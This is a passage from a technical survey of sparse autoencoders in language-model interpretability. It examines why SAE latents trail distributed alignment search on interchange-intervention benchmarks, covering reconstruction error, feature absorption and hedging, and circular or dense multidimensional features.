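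In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the rest of the error, which the linear map can't predict, stayed about the same size as the dictionary got wider, provided the number of active latents didn't change. Searching for better latent values while keeping the dictionary fixed reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but hardly affected this part of the error.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses the error by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction and then adding back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error. Both parts improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the SAE does leave out things the model uses. But for the argument to hold, a small part of the error must have an outsized effect on one task. These results are averages over general text, so they neither support that claim nor rule it out.

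An earlier result offers less support than it first seemed to. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed predictions more than randomly changing them by the same amount. Follow-up studies found that this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the usual scores understate the error. It reports that a single direction can account for much of the variance in a model's activations. As the size rule predicts, SAEs reconstruct this direction almost exactly, and less than 0.3% of the total error lies along it. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining content is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported figure. With $w = 0.9$, a reported 2% unexplained means about 20% of the remaining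 content is unexplained. Letting the dominant direction bypass the SAE reduced the error on the remaining content by 34% in Qwen-2.5 7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

Missing information could also explain why SAEs do poorly at tasks that only involve reading activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs and linear probes detect harmful intent in kinds of prompts not seen in training. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which are simple classifiers that can use the whole activation. Lost information could explain this result, but so could latents that divide the relevant concept badly.

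### Swaps that leave the error behind

Because Mueller and colleagues keep the base's reconstruction error in every swap of SAE latents, the error limits what a swap can achieve. Write $e_b$ and $e_s$ for the errors on the base and the source. A mask that selects every latent then produces

$$h' = \hat h_s + e_b = h_s - (e_s - e_b),$$

while swapping the full vector produces $h_s$. Any information in $e_s - e_b$ stays behind. In the earlier example with Paris and Tokyo, this difference is $(0, 1, 0)$, so swapping all four latents gives a continent value of 6.2, whereas the full swap gives 7.

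The best-layer scores on the two multiple-choice tasks are consistent with such a loss:

| Variable and task | Model | Full vector | Masked neurons | Masked SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colours | Gemma-2 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Answer letter, colours | Llama-3.1 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Answer letter, science | Gemma-2 | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| Answer letter, science | Llama-3.1 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
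| Position, colours | Gemma-2 | 77 | 84 | 65 |
| Position, colours | Llama-3.1 | 68 | 73 | 65 |
| Position, science | Gemma-2 | 74 | 80 | 70 |
| Position, science | Llama-3.1 | 72 | 82 | 67 |

The latents score below the full vector in all eight rows. The answer letter is the most informative case because replacing the last token's whole activation at the final layer is bound to produce the source's answer. If a mask selected every latent there, only the error term could make it fail.

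Training may instead have missed the best mask. Each latent is active on few prompts, so its switch gets little feedback. On the colour questions, training made eight passes over about 300 examples in batches of 64, or about 40 updates.

But more training didn't help Gemma-2 much. On the science questions, training used about 9,000 examples and roughly 375 updates, and the latents still scored 89 on the answer letter. With the same procedure, neurons scored 99 and principal components scored 98. Mueller and colleagues also used no penalty on the number of selected units, so the loss didn't discourage a mask that selected everything. For the answer letter in Gemma-2, the reconstruction error is probably the better explanation. In Llama-3.1, the latents reach 99 on colours, so the error can't be lowering the score much there.

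For the position, the two explanations are harder to separate. Masked neurons beat the full vector in all four rows, so leaving part of the activation unchanged clearly helps. The latents might miss that benefit because of reconstruction error or poor selection. A simple control would be to score a mask that selects every latent. For the answer letter in Gemma-2, a score near 100 would mean mask training was at fault, while a score near 90 would point to reconstruction error.

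### Variables that survive reconstruction

The main objection to this explanation is that an SAE could reconstruct an activation perfectly and still not isolate a variable. Plain neurons are an extreme case, since their values reproduce the activation exactly. In the Paris and Tokyo example, ignoring the third entry, swapping the first neuron raises the continent value by 4.2 and the language value by 5.6. Swapping the second changes them by 0.8 and −0.6, and swapping both raises each by 5. None of these swaps raises the continent value by 5 and leaves the language value unchanged.

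MIB shows the same problem in real models. For the position on science questions in Gemma-2, DAS averages 76 across layers, while masked neurons average 63 and masked principal components 64. Neurons and principal components have no reconstruction error, so it cannot explain why they score 12 or 13 points below DAS. Masked latents average 54, and lost information might account for the further drop of 9 or 10 points.

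Reconstruction loss might account for more of the deficit in Llama-3.1, where neurons and principal components average 69 and 72 on the same variable, close to the 74 of DAS, while the latents average only 55. It is therefore a plausible cause of much of the deficit on abstract variables such as position. It doesn't explain most of the gap on cities, because neurons lose no information and still do almost as badly there as the latents.

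## The case that dictionaries split and absorb related concepts

An SAE can keep all the information about a variable but store it in a form that prevents any mask from swapping the variable cleanly. The sparsity penalty encourages the SAE to merge a general concept, such as being in Europe, into the specific concepts that imply it, such as being Paris. According to this explanation, many latents therefore carry several attributes. A mask can only include or exclude a whole latent, whereas DAS can learn a direction for one attribute.

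### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose that the activation for any European city contains a direction $e$ of length one, which represents Europe. Paris adds a second direction $p$, also of length one and at right angles to $e$, for everything that sets it apart from other European cities, including its country. The activation for Paris is then $e + p$. Two different dictionaries can rebuild it exactly:

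| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the "Europe" latent | $e$ | $e$ |
| Its value for Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder direction of the "Paris" latent | $p$ | $(e+p)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Its value for Paris | 1 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of latent values | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

The standard penalty is $2\lambda$ for the separate latents and $1.41\lambda$ for the absorbed ones. If the penalty is instead a fixed $\lambda$ per active latent, the totals are $2\lambda$ and $\lambda$ respectively. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents has no penalty, but absorption frees one of them to reduce the error elsewhere. For European cities without latents of their own, the loss is the same in both dictionaries. Absorption therefore lowers the loss whenever Paris comes up and never raises it, so training produces a "Europe" latent that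 fires on European cities except Paris.

*C²R* proves a more general version. Let the Europe component have size $a$ and the Paris component size $b$, and let the "Paris" latent take over a share $\alpha$ of the Europe component. The two latent values then add up to

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \sqrt{\alpha^2a^2 + b^2},$$

which is less than $a + b$ for any $\alpha$ above zero. With $a = b = 1$, the sum is 2 without absorption, 1.62 when $\alpha$ is a half and 1.41 when it is one. The standard penalty thus rewards even partial absorption, while a limit on the number of active latents rewards only the complete kind.

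Absorption depends on one feature always implying another, as Paris implies Europe. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this using an SAE with four latents trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing on cases that contained both, and the second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The SAE still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

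With a large enough dictionary, the SAE can replace the general latent with separate latents for French cities, German cities and so on, which is called feature splitting. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but we would learn nothing from it.

### What absorption does to a swap

Now let Tokyo's activation be $a + t$, where $a$ represents Asia and $t$ represents what is specific to Tokyo, including its country. All four directions are at right angles to each other. To move Paris to Asia but keep it in France, we want the activation to become $a + p$. With four separate latents, swapping "Europe" for "Asia" gives $a + p$.

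Suppose instead that "Paris" has absorbed Europe and "Tokyo" has absorbed Asia. The general latents are then at zero for both cities, so swapping them changes nothing. The possible results are:

| Latents swapped | Activation after the swap | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Europe" and "Asia" | $e + p$ | Europe | France |
| "Paris" and "Tokyo" | $a + t$ | Asia | Japan |
| "Tokyo" only | $e + p + a + t$ | Both | Both |
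| "Paris" only | 0 | Neither | Neither |

The first mask meets the isolation requirement but not the cause requirement, and the second meets cause but not isolation. The first amounts to doing nothing and the second to replacing the whole activation, two trivial methods that each score about 50 on MIB's balanced prompts. DAS can choose the subspace spanned by $e$ and $a$ and produce $a + p$, because it isn't restricted to the decoder directions.

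A mask has to work for all cities at once, so its score depends on how many of them have absorbed their continent. If a fifth have, and base and source are drawn independently, 36% of the pairs include at least one such city. A mask with only the general latents would then change the continent in at most 64% of cases and preserve the other attributes in every case, for a balanced score of at most 82, compared with 100 for a perfect subspace. A moderate amount of absorption could therefore produce a gap as large as many of those in MIB.

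### First letters in real models

To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a general concept with a reliable list of everything that falls under it. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave Gemma-2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that new word, using 80% of the words. On the remaining words, they compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries they tested had latents that matched the probes.

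One dictionary at layer 3 has a latent, number 6510, that seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

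The model also uses that part of the latent. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, zeroing what remained had no significant effect. A researcher who wants to change the first letter of "short" without changing its meaning would have the same problem with latent 1085 as with "Paris" in the example.

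*A is for Absorption* calculates an absorption rate from words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and a decoder direction at least slightly aligned with the probe's. Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser dictionaries showed more of it. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which the main latent activates weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature.

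Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure to cover those cases too. With their benchmark's code, *C²R* reports the following rates for SAEs with about 100 active latents, trained with and without its own penalty on redundant latents:

| SAE design | Model and layer | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
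| BatchTopK | Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| BatchTopK | Llama-3 8B, layer 20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| BatchTopK | Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The rate varies a lot between models and is close to zero in Qwen3. These rates are for spelling, and the rate for other concepts, such as continents, could be much higher or lower.

Splitting, by contrast, is rare on this task. Chanin and colleagues count a letter as split if a classifier that reads two latents does clearly better than one that reads only the best latent. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, one latent represents words that start with a capital L and another represents words that start with a small l. But in the BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, a letter had only 1.1 main latents on average.

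### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption grows with the width of the dictionary, but narrow dictionaries also mix concepts, for a different reason. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, it can lower its reconstruction loss by adding some of the missing feature to the latent for the other. They call this feature hedging.

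Take an SAE with a single latent, no biases and the same direction for encoding and decoding. Suppose that 30% of activations are $e$, for a European city outside France, 10% are $e + f$, for a French city, and the rest are zero. If the latent points exactly along $e$, it misses $f$ in every French city, and the average squared error is 0.10. The direction with the lowest error is about $0.96e + 0.29f$, which reduces the average to 0.07. This direction adds a small error on European cities outside France but reduces the error on French cities.

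Swapping this latent changes the country as well as the continent. Setting it to zero for a German city removes about 0.92 of the Europe direction, but also subtracts 0.28 of the France direction, which wasn't there. Stronger sparsity doesn't help, because the French component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Hedging can occur even without a strict hierarchy, when two features merely tend to occur together. The latent for one feature can then pick up some of the missing feature, although a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If one feature tends to be absent when the other is present, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty has no effect on this.

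To detect hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected by chance. In one case, the new latent represented links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most represented an HTML attribute that appears mainly in such links.

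Tests on Gemma-2 2B covered SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was by far the worst in those with 4,096 or fewer, but every SAE showed some. Narrowing the dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar tradeoff because their smallest parts are effectively narrow dictionaries.

The paper suggests that hedging may be a core reason why SAEs do worse than supervised methods, but this is a conjecture because the paper did not compare hedging with the results of interchange interventions. Hedging, like several other kinds of mixing, would fit MIB's results on cities, where SAE latents change the target attribute to some extent but tend to disturb others.

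### Supervised dictionaries on the names task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAEs in a more favourable setting. GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John like those in MIB, in which John gives something away and the answer is "Mary". An earlier study had identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that produce the answer, and three attributes that matter to those heads: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

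The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. For example, the vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. To change John to Mary, one subtracts John's vector and adds Mary's. This method is simpler than DAS because it requires no training on the effects of swaps.

For the SAE, they removed one latent from the activation and added one from the activation of a prompt with the desired name. They chose either the pair that brought the activation closest to its target or the pair that best matched the old and new names. An edit counted as accurate if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the real target activation. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an edit using a latent that carries every attribute could count as accurate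 by overwriting everything.

SAEs with the standard loss did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, did much better than standard SAEs. TopK SAEs also did much better, and came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the search covered all latents. An SAE can therefore nearly match a supervised method on some variables.

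These SAEs had two advantages over the ones in MIB, though. Makelov and colleagues trained them on activations from the names task, and set the TopK SAEs to three active latents, one for each attribute. Standard SAEs did even worse when trained on general web text than when trained on the task. They also tested a small model trained on children's stories, using TopK SAEs trained on that model's general training data. Changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit.

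Absorption is also less likely in the names task, because names and order vary independently and so no attribute implies another. But Makelov and colleagues note that an SAE with about 100,000 latents could still merge the attributes, by having one latent for every combination of the two names and their order and representing each prompt with a single latent. The SAEs they trained were much narrower, but they found two other problems.

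The first, called occlusion, happens when two attributes share an activation and one has larger vectors. The SAE then learns latents mainly for the larger one. In one attention head, removing either the single name or the repeated name changes the model's preference by about the same amount. Yet with the best settings, the SAEs had a reasonably good latent for 85% of the single names but only 10% of the repeated ones. Shrinking the single name's vectors inside the activations raised the number of latents for repeated names. This is direct evidence, at one site in a real model, that an SAE can neglect a small variable that the model uses, as the previous section claimed.

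The second problem, over-splitting, affected the order of the names. The order has only two values, but the SAEs divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same name order. These sets overlapped little, and none had a clear meaning. Training with other random seeds or on other data produced similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the pattern.

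Over-splitting also appeared in artificial data made of two round clouds of points. An SAE with enough randomly initialized latents reached a lower total loss than one with a single ideal latent for each cloud, and more data did not change this. Splitting can therefore lower the loss even when the variable has just two values and no subtypes. Makelov and colleagues add that this isn't necessarily a failure of the SAE, since the order of the names may not belong in the sparsest description of the activation.

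### Does this lower intervention scores?

Splitting alone does not necessarily lower a dictionary's scores. A mask can include any number of latents, so if ten latents carry the order of the names and nothing else, it can swap all ten. It can also include the latents for both capital L and small l. Even in the names task, where edits began with two latents, allowing more improved the standard SAEs only slightly. Splitting does make the mask harder to train, because each latent fires on fewer prompts. It does more damage if the resulting latents also carry other attributes. A latent for French cities, for example, carries both the continent and the country, so it causes the same problem as an absorbed latent.

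If absorption lowers scores, SAEs with less absorption should do better on interchange interventions. Karvonen and colleagues measured both absorption and RAVEL scores on a suite of more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures at the usual sparsity levels. They reconstruct activations slightly worse than the leading designs, so better reconstruction can't explain their lead. Allowing more active latents also improved both measures, but it improves reconstruction too, which could itself raise RAVEL scores because this version of RAVEL doesn't add the reconstruction error back.

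The unchanged RAVEL score in *C²R* is cleaner evidence because the SAEs being compared differ only in the added penalty, and it counts against the link. The penalty did help on two other tests. In one, researchers zero latents to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions, and the score rose from 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 is complete success. In the other, they check whether zeroing the latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected, and the score rose from 0.005 to 0.023. Both tests limit the number of latents zeroed, whereas the RAVEL mask can include any number. Less absorption may therefore help mainly when the researcher can change only a few latents.

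RAVEL may also not be sensitive enough to detect the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues found that trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on it, while one whose encoder they had frozen at random values still scored 0.63. If a random encoder lowers the score by only about 0.1, a change in absorption could easily go unnoticed. Higher scores were possible, since a supervised subspace combined with a mask reached 0.87 in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

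No published study appears to correlate absorption with RAVEL scores or IIA across SAEs, although Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption and RAVEL scores on the same dictionaries. The link between absorption and the gap to DAS is therefore inferred from the mechanism. Comparing cities within one dictionary would test it more directly. If absorption causes the gap, continent swaps using the dictionary should fail mostly for cities on which the general latent does not activate, while DAS should perform about equally well whether or not the latent activates.

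MIB scores give this explanation only limited support. Neurons have no sparsity penalty and can't absorb concepts in this sense, yet on cities they do almost as badly as the latents. The latents fall furthest behind neurons on the position of the correct option, where absorption is a weaker explanation because the position doesn't follow from any particular word or colour. Makelov and colleagues' findings on the order of names make over-splitting or occlusion more plausible there, but nobody seems to have checked MIB's dictionaries for either.

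## The case that some variables need several dimensions at once

DAS swaps a block of dimensions together, from 16 to 2,048 in MIB, while an SAE uses a few active latents with one direction each. The SAE's approach suits a variable that is either present or absent, but works less well for one whose values the model arranges around a circle or on a curved surface, or keeps in a component that is active on almost every token. The SAE may split such a variable among many latents. A mask that misses some of those latents, or picks up other content with them, makes a worse swap than a learned subspace.

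### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day about 51 degrees further on. The circle lies in a plane, so DAS with $k = 2$ can learn that plane and turn Monday into any other day. One dimension isn't enough. Monday is at $(1, 0)$ and Thursday at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, so replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's gives $(-0.90, 0)$, which is halfway between Thursday and Friday.

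An SAE could also cover the plane with only four latents, one for each direction along each axis, since latent values can't be negative. But most days would then activate two latents at once. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the sparsity penalty discourages this, so they expect the SAE to learn many latents instead, each pointing at a different part of the circle.

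The number of latents needed depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be. If only one latent is active, a point at an angle $\theta$ from its direction leaves an error of $\sin\theta$. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the largest angle between a point and its nearest direction is $180/N$ degrees. Keeping the error below 0.1 requires 32 latents, and below 0.01 requires 315. Seven latents would leave no error if the model produced only the seven exact points for the days of the week, but real models also produce points in between. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than plain "Monday" does.

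In the version with seven latents, if Monday is the base and Thursday is the source, swapping all seven latents gives Thursday exactly. If the mask includes Thursday's latent but not Monday's, the result is the sum of the two days, a vector of length 0.45 that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the mask includes Monday's latent but not Thursday's, nothing remains in the plane, so later layers receive no day.

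Splitting a circle among latents, like other kinds of splitting, is harmless as long as the mask selects all of them and they encode nothing else. But with 32 latents, each is active on the base or the source in only about one pair in sixteen, which makes the mask harder to train.

### Circles that models use

Before 2024, much interpretability research assumed that a language model represents each concept along a single line. Engels and colleagues looked for exceptions. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift could split it into parts that vary independently or that are never active together. By this definition, latitude and longitude could be separate features if they vary independently, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle could not.

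Multidimensional features can be found by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, this method revealed circular representations of the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, it revealed circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. For each layer, they trained a probe to find the circle within the first five principal components. They then moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much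 as replacing the entire activation, so the plane is enough to determine which day the model starts counting from. But the edit overwrote everything else, so it doesn't show that one can change the day while preserving other information, as MIB requires.

A further result complicates the case against SAEs, because it shows that an SAE had learned a good plane without labels, though as a group of latents rather than as one unit. Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mistral 7B using the plane from this group, and used labels only to fit the circle within it. At layer 8, the edit put the new answer's score 2.01 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained probe's plane. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's had practically no effect.

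It is unclear how common such features are. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on the measures of irreducibility, and Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) later reported curved arrangements in Llama-3.1 8B for colours, temperatures and ages as well as days. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.) When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually.

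### The number of latents in theory

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the calculation for the circle to features with any number of dimensions. Suppose that a feature has $d$ dimensions and size $t$, and that the SAE may use at most $k$ latents to reconstruct it on any one input. If $k$ is less than $d$, keeping every error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least

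$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the range of the feature's values but not on the error.

With one active latent, the exponent is $d - 1$, so the requirement grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Making the error ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 10 for a circle, 100 for a three-dimensional feature and ten million for an eight-dimensional one. Allowing four active latents reduces the factor for eight dimensions from ten million to ten. Once the number of active latents $k$ reaches $d$, a set of $d$ directions reconstructs the feature perfectly, provided their values can be negative.

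The theorem requires the feature's values to fill a solid patch of the sphere in its subspace. Seven fixed days don't fill such a patch, which is why seven latents were enough for them. The theorem also requires fewer active latents than the feature has dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the result to activations that contain several features, but $k$ then counts every active latent, including those for other features. SAEs usually keep dozens of latents active, so the theorem doesn't rule out a compact code for a circle. It applies only to features with more dimensions than the SAE has active latents, or to SAEs that use very few latents per feature for some other reason.

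Their second result is that the loss can favor extra latents even when a compact code is available. Suppose two latents point along the axes of the plane, and a point of length one lies at 45 degrees between them. If the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the latent values, the best value for each latent is 0.61, which gives a loss of 0.131. Adding a third latent that points straight at 45 degrees lowers the loss to 0.095, although the first two already covered the plane. The same kind of reduction in loss led the "Paris" latent to absorb Europe.

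Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction within the subspace, other than the axes themselves, lowers the average loss if the penalty is small enough. The proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the whole sphere and that every input gets the best possible latent values. It covers only the standard penalty on the sum of latent values, so it doesn't apply to TopK. It also doesn't show that training ends with a fragmented dictionary.

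### The number of latents in practice

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on artificial circles and spheres and found that the number of latents that helped reduce the loss depended on whether the points varied in distance from the centre. When all points were the same distance from the centre, the loss on a circle kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents, and some higher-dimensional spheres could occupy at least 10,000 latents. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents, probably one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each of the $d$ axes.

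This seems to conflict with the proof, in which extra directions help at any distance large enough relative to the penalty. The difference may come from the encoder. A latent fires when its input passes a fixed threshold, so a latent that responds to a narrow range of angles at one distance responds to a wider range further out. The proof doesn't have this restriction because it assumes the best latent values for each input. Real circles also appear to vary in distance. Engels and colleagues found that their groups of days and months varied most in intensity, which makes the shape closer to a cone.

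If SAEs kept adding latents to common manifolds, they would have fewer left for rare features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common manifold took up so much of the dictionary that an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only three million features. They looked for signs of this in Gemma Scope. Many latents on one small manifold should have nearly identical decoder directions, but few latents in Gemma Scope did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with an almost identical neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. The study leaves open whether real SAEs have this problem.

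Dalili and Mahdavi also counted latents in an experiment with known features. Each artificial activation combined four of 256 features, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the SAE's contribution to a feature:

| Dimensions of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, with 64 active at a time | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
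| Latents, with 32 active at a time | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

In nine of the ten cases, the SAE uses about $2d$ latents per feature, as in the toy experiments with varying distance. The exception is the 16-dimensional feature with a limit of 32 active latents. Four such features would need at least 64 active latents between them, more than the limit allowed. The SAE used hundreds of latents for each feature and still explained only 47% of the variance in the feature's subspace. Fragmentation of this kind appeared here only when the limit on active latents was too low for the largest features.

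In Llama-3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that many overlapping SAE latents share a manifold and no small group spans it, which they call dilution. They trained five SAE designs on layer 19, with 64 to 256 active latents. For each manifold, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well after they had selected more latents than the manifold had dimensions. For the days of the week, different latents responded most strongly to different days. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and so peaked every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

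The representation of months in Mistral 7B is similarly spread across many SAE latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in an existing SAE for their response to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the set's total activation.

Bhalla and colleagues also found latents with mixed selectivity, which respond to more than one kind of content. These are a bigger problem for a mask than the number of latents, for the same reason that absorbed latents are. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that changing a single latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off the manifold. But their evidence is about reconstruction, and they don't test a mask over the whole group in an interchange intervention.

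### Components that are active on most tokens

Sparsity is also a poor match for information that a model needs on nearly every token. Many SAEs contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and some researchers regarded these as a training fault. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma-2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They trained an SAE, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents evidently come from something in the activations.

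Sun and colleagues identified several functions for dense latents in Gemma-2 2B. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others distinguish words such as nouns and verbs from function words such as "the", promote next tokens that start with a particular letter, or reconstruct the first principal component. One pair affects the model's confidence in its predictions. When the researchers removed the pair's direction, the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens.

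Another group of dense latents, in the middle layers, seems to track the current topic. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Strengthening one latent of such a pair often moved the continuation towards the topic that latent had marked in that text. When an AI judge had to match the continuations to examples from other texts, it found most of them unclear. Together, these categories cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

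Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a line. Suppose the base is at −1 on the line and the source is at +1. Swapping both latents gives +1. Swapping only one gives 0, because it either removes the −1 without adding the +1 or adds the +1 without removing the −1.

A mask can solve that problem by including both latents, but a second problem is harder to solve. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the variables inside it. Latents that are often active together can reconstruct a subspace equally well from many sets of axes. The two neurons in the rotated "p and q" network were misaligned in the same way, which DAS corrects by learning the rotation. If a variable shares a dense subspace with others, this misalignment would explain a gap between DAS and masked latents even when reconstruction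 is perfect.

Sun and colleagues found dense latents that promote tokens with a given first letter, with separate latents for C and D at layer 25. Of the functions they found, this one is closest to a variable in MIB, the answer letter. At the best layer, latents also come closer to matching DAS on the answer letter than on any other variable, so this form of density does no obvious harm.

### DAS's lead and its number of dimensions

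If DAS wins because it can swap many dimensions together, its lead should be largest on the variables that need the most. Mueller and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions for each variable in advance. The table shows how far DAS leads masked SAE latents in points of IIA, with Gemma-2 before the slash and Llama-3.1 after it:

| Variable | DAS dimensions | Lead, mean over layers | Lead, best layers |
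|---|---|---|---|
| Carry digit | 16 / 16 | −1 / 16 | −9 / 10 |
| Position, colours | 16 / 16 | 26 / 19 | 28 / 26 |
| Position, science | 16 / 16 | 22 / 19 | 18 / 17 |
| Continent | 288 / 512 | 11 / 11 | 13 / 11 |
| Country | 288 / 512 | 8 / 8 | 11 / 7 |
| Language | 288 / 512 | 9 / 8 | 11 / 13 |
| Answer letter, colours | 1,152 / 2,048 | 22 / 14 | 7 / 1 |
| Answer letter, science | 1,152 / 2,048 | 18 / 14 | 5 / 5 |

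DAS's lead over sparse dictionaries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions it is given. The lead is largest on the position of the correct option, where DAS has 16 dimensions, and about half as large on city attributes, where it has 18 to 32 times as many. This is only a rough test, because the experimenters chose these numbers, which may be far from the number of dimensions the model uses. Mueller and colleagues let DAS use half of the activation's dimensions for the answer letter, reasoning that token embeddings occupy a high-dimensional space, and took the number for city attributes from RAVEL's experiments.

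Other studies suggest that DAS's dimension count is a poor guide to how many dimensions a variable needs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) used DAS to locate an intermediate variable in GPT-2 Small as the model added three numbers, and the results were stable with subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to the carry in four-digit addition in two checkpoints of a model. The learned subspace covered just over half of the 4,096 dimensions in both, yet the swaps worked on only 1 of 64 held-out pairs in one checkpoint and 8 of 64 in the other. A large subspace doesn't help if the model doesn't represent the variable in a form that a linear swap can isolate.

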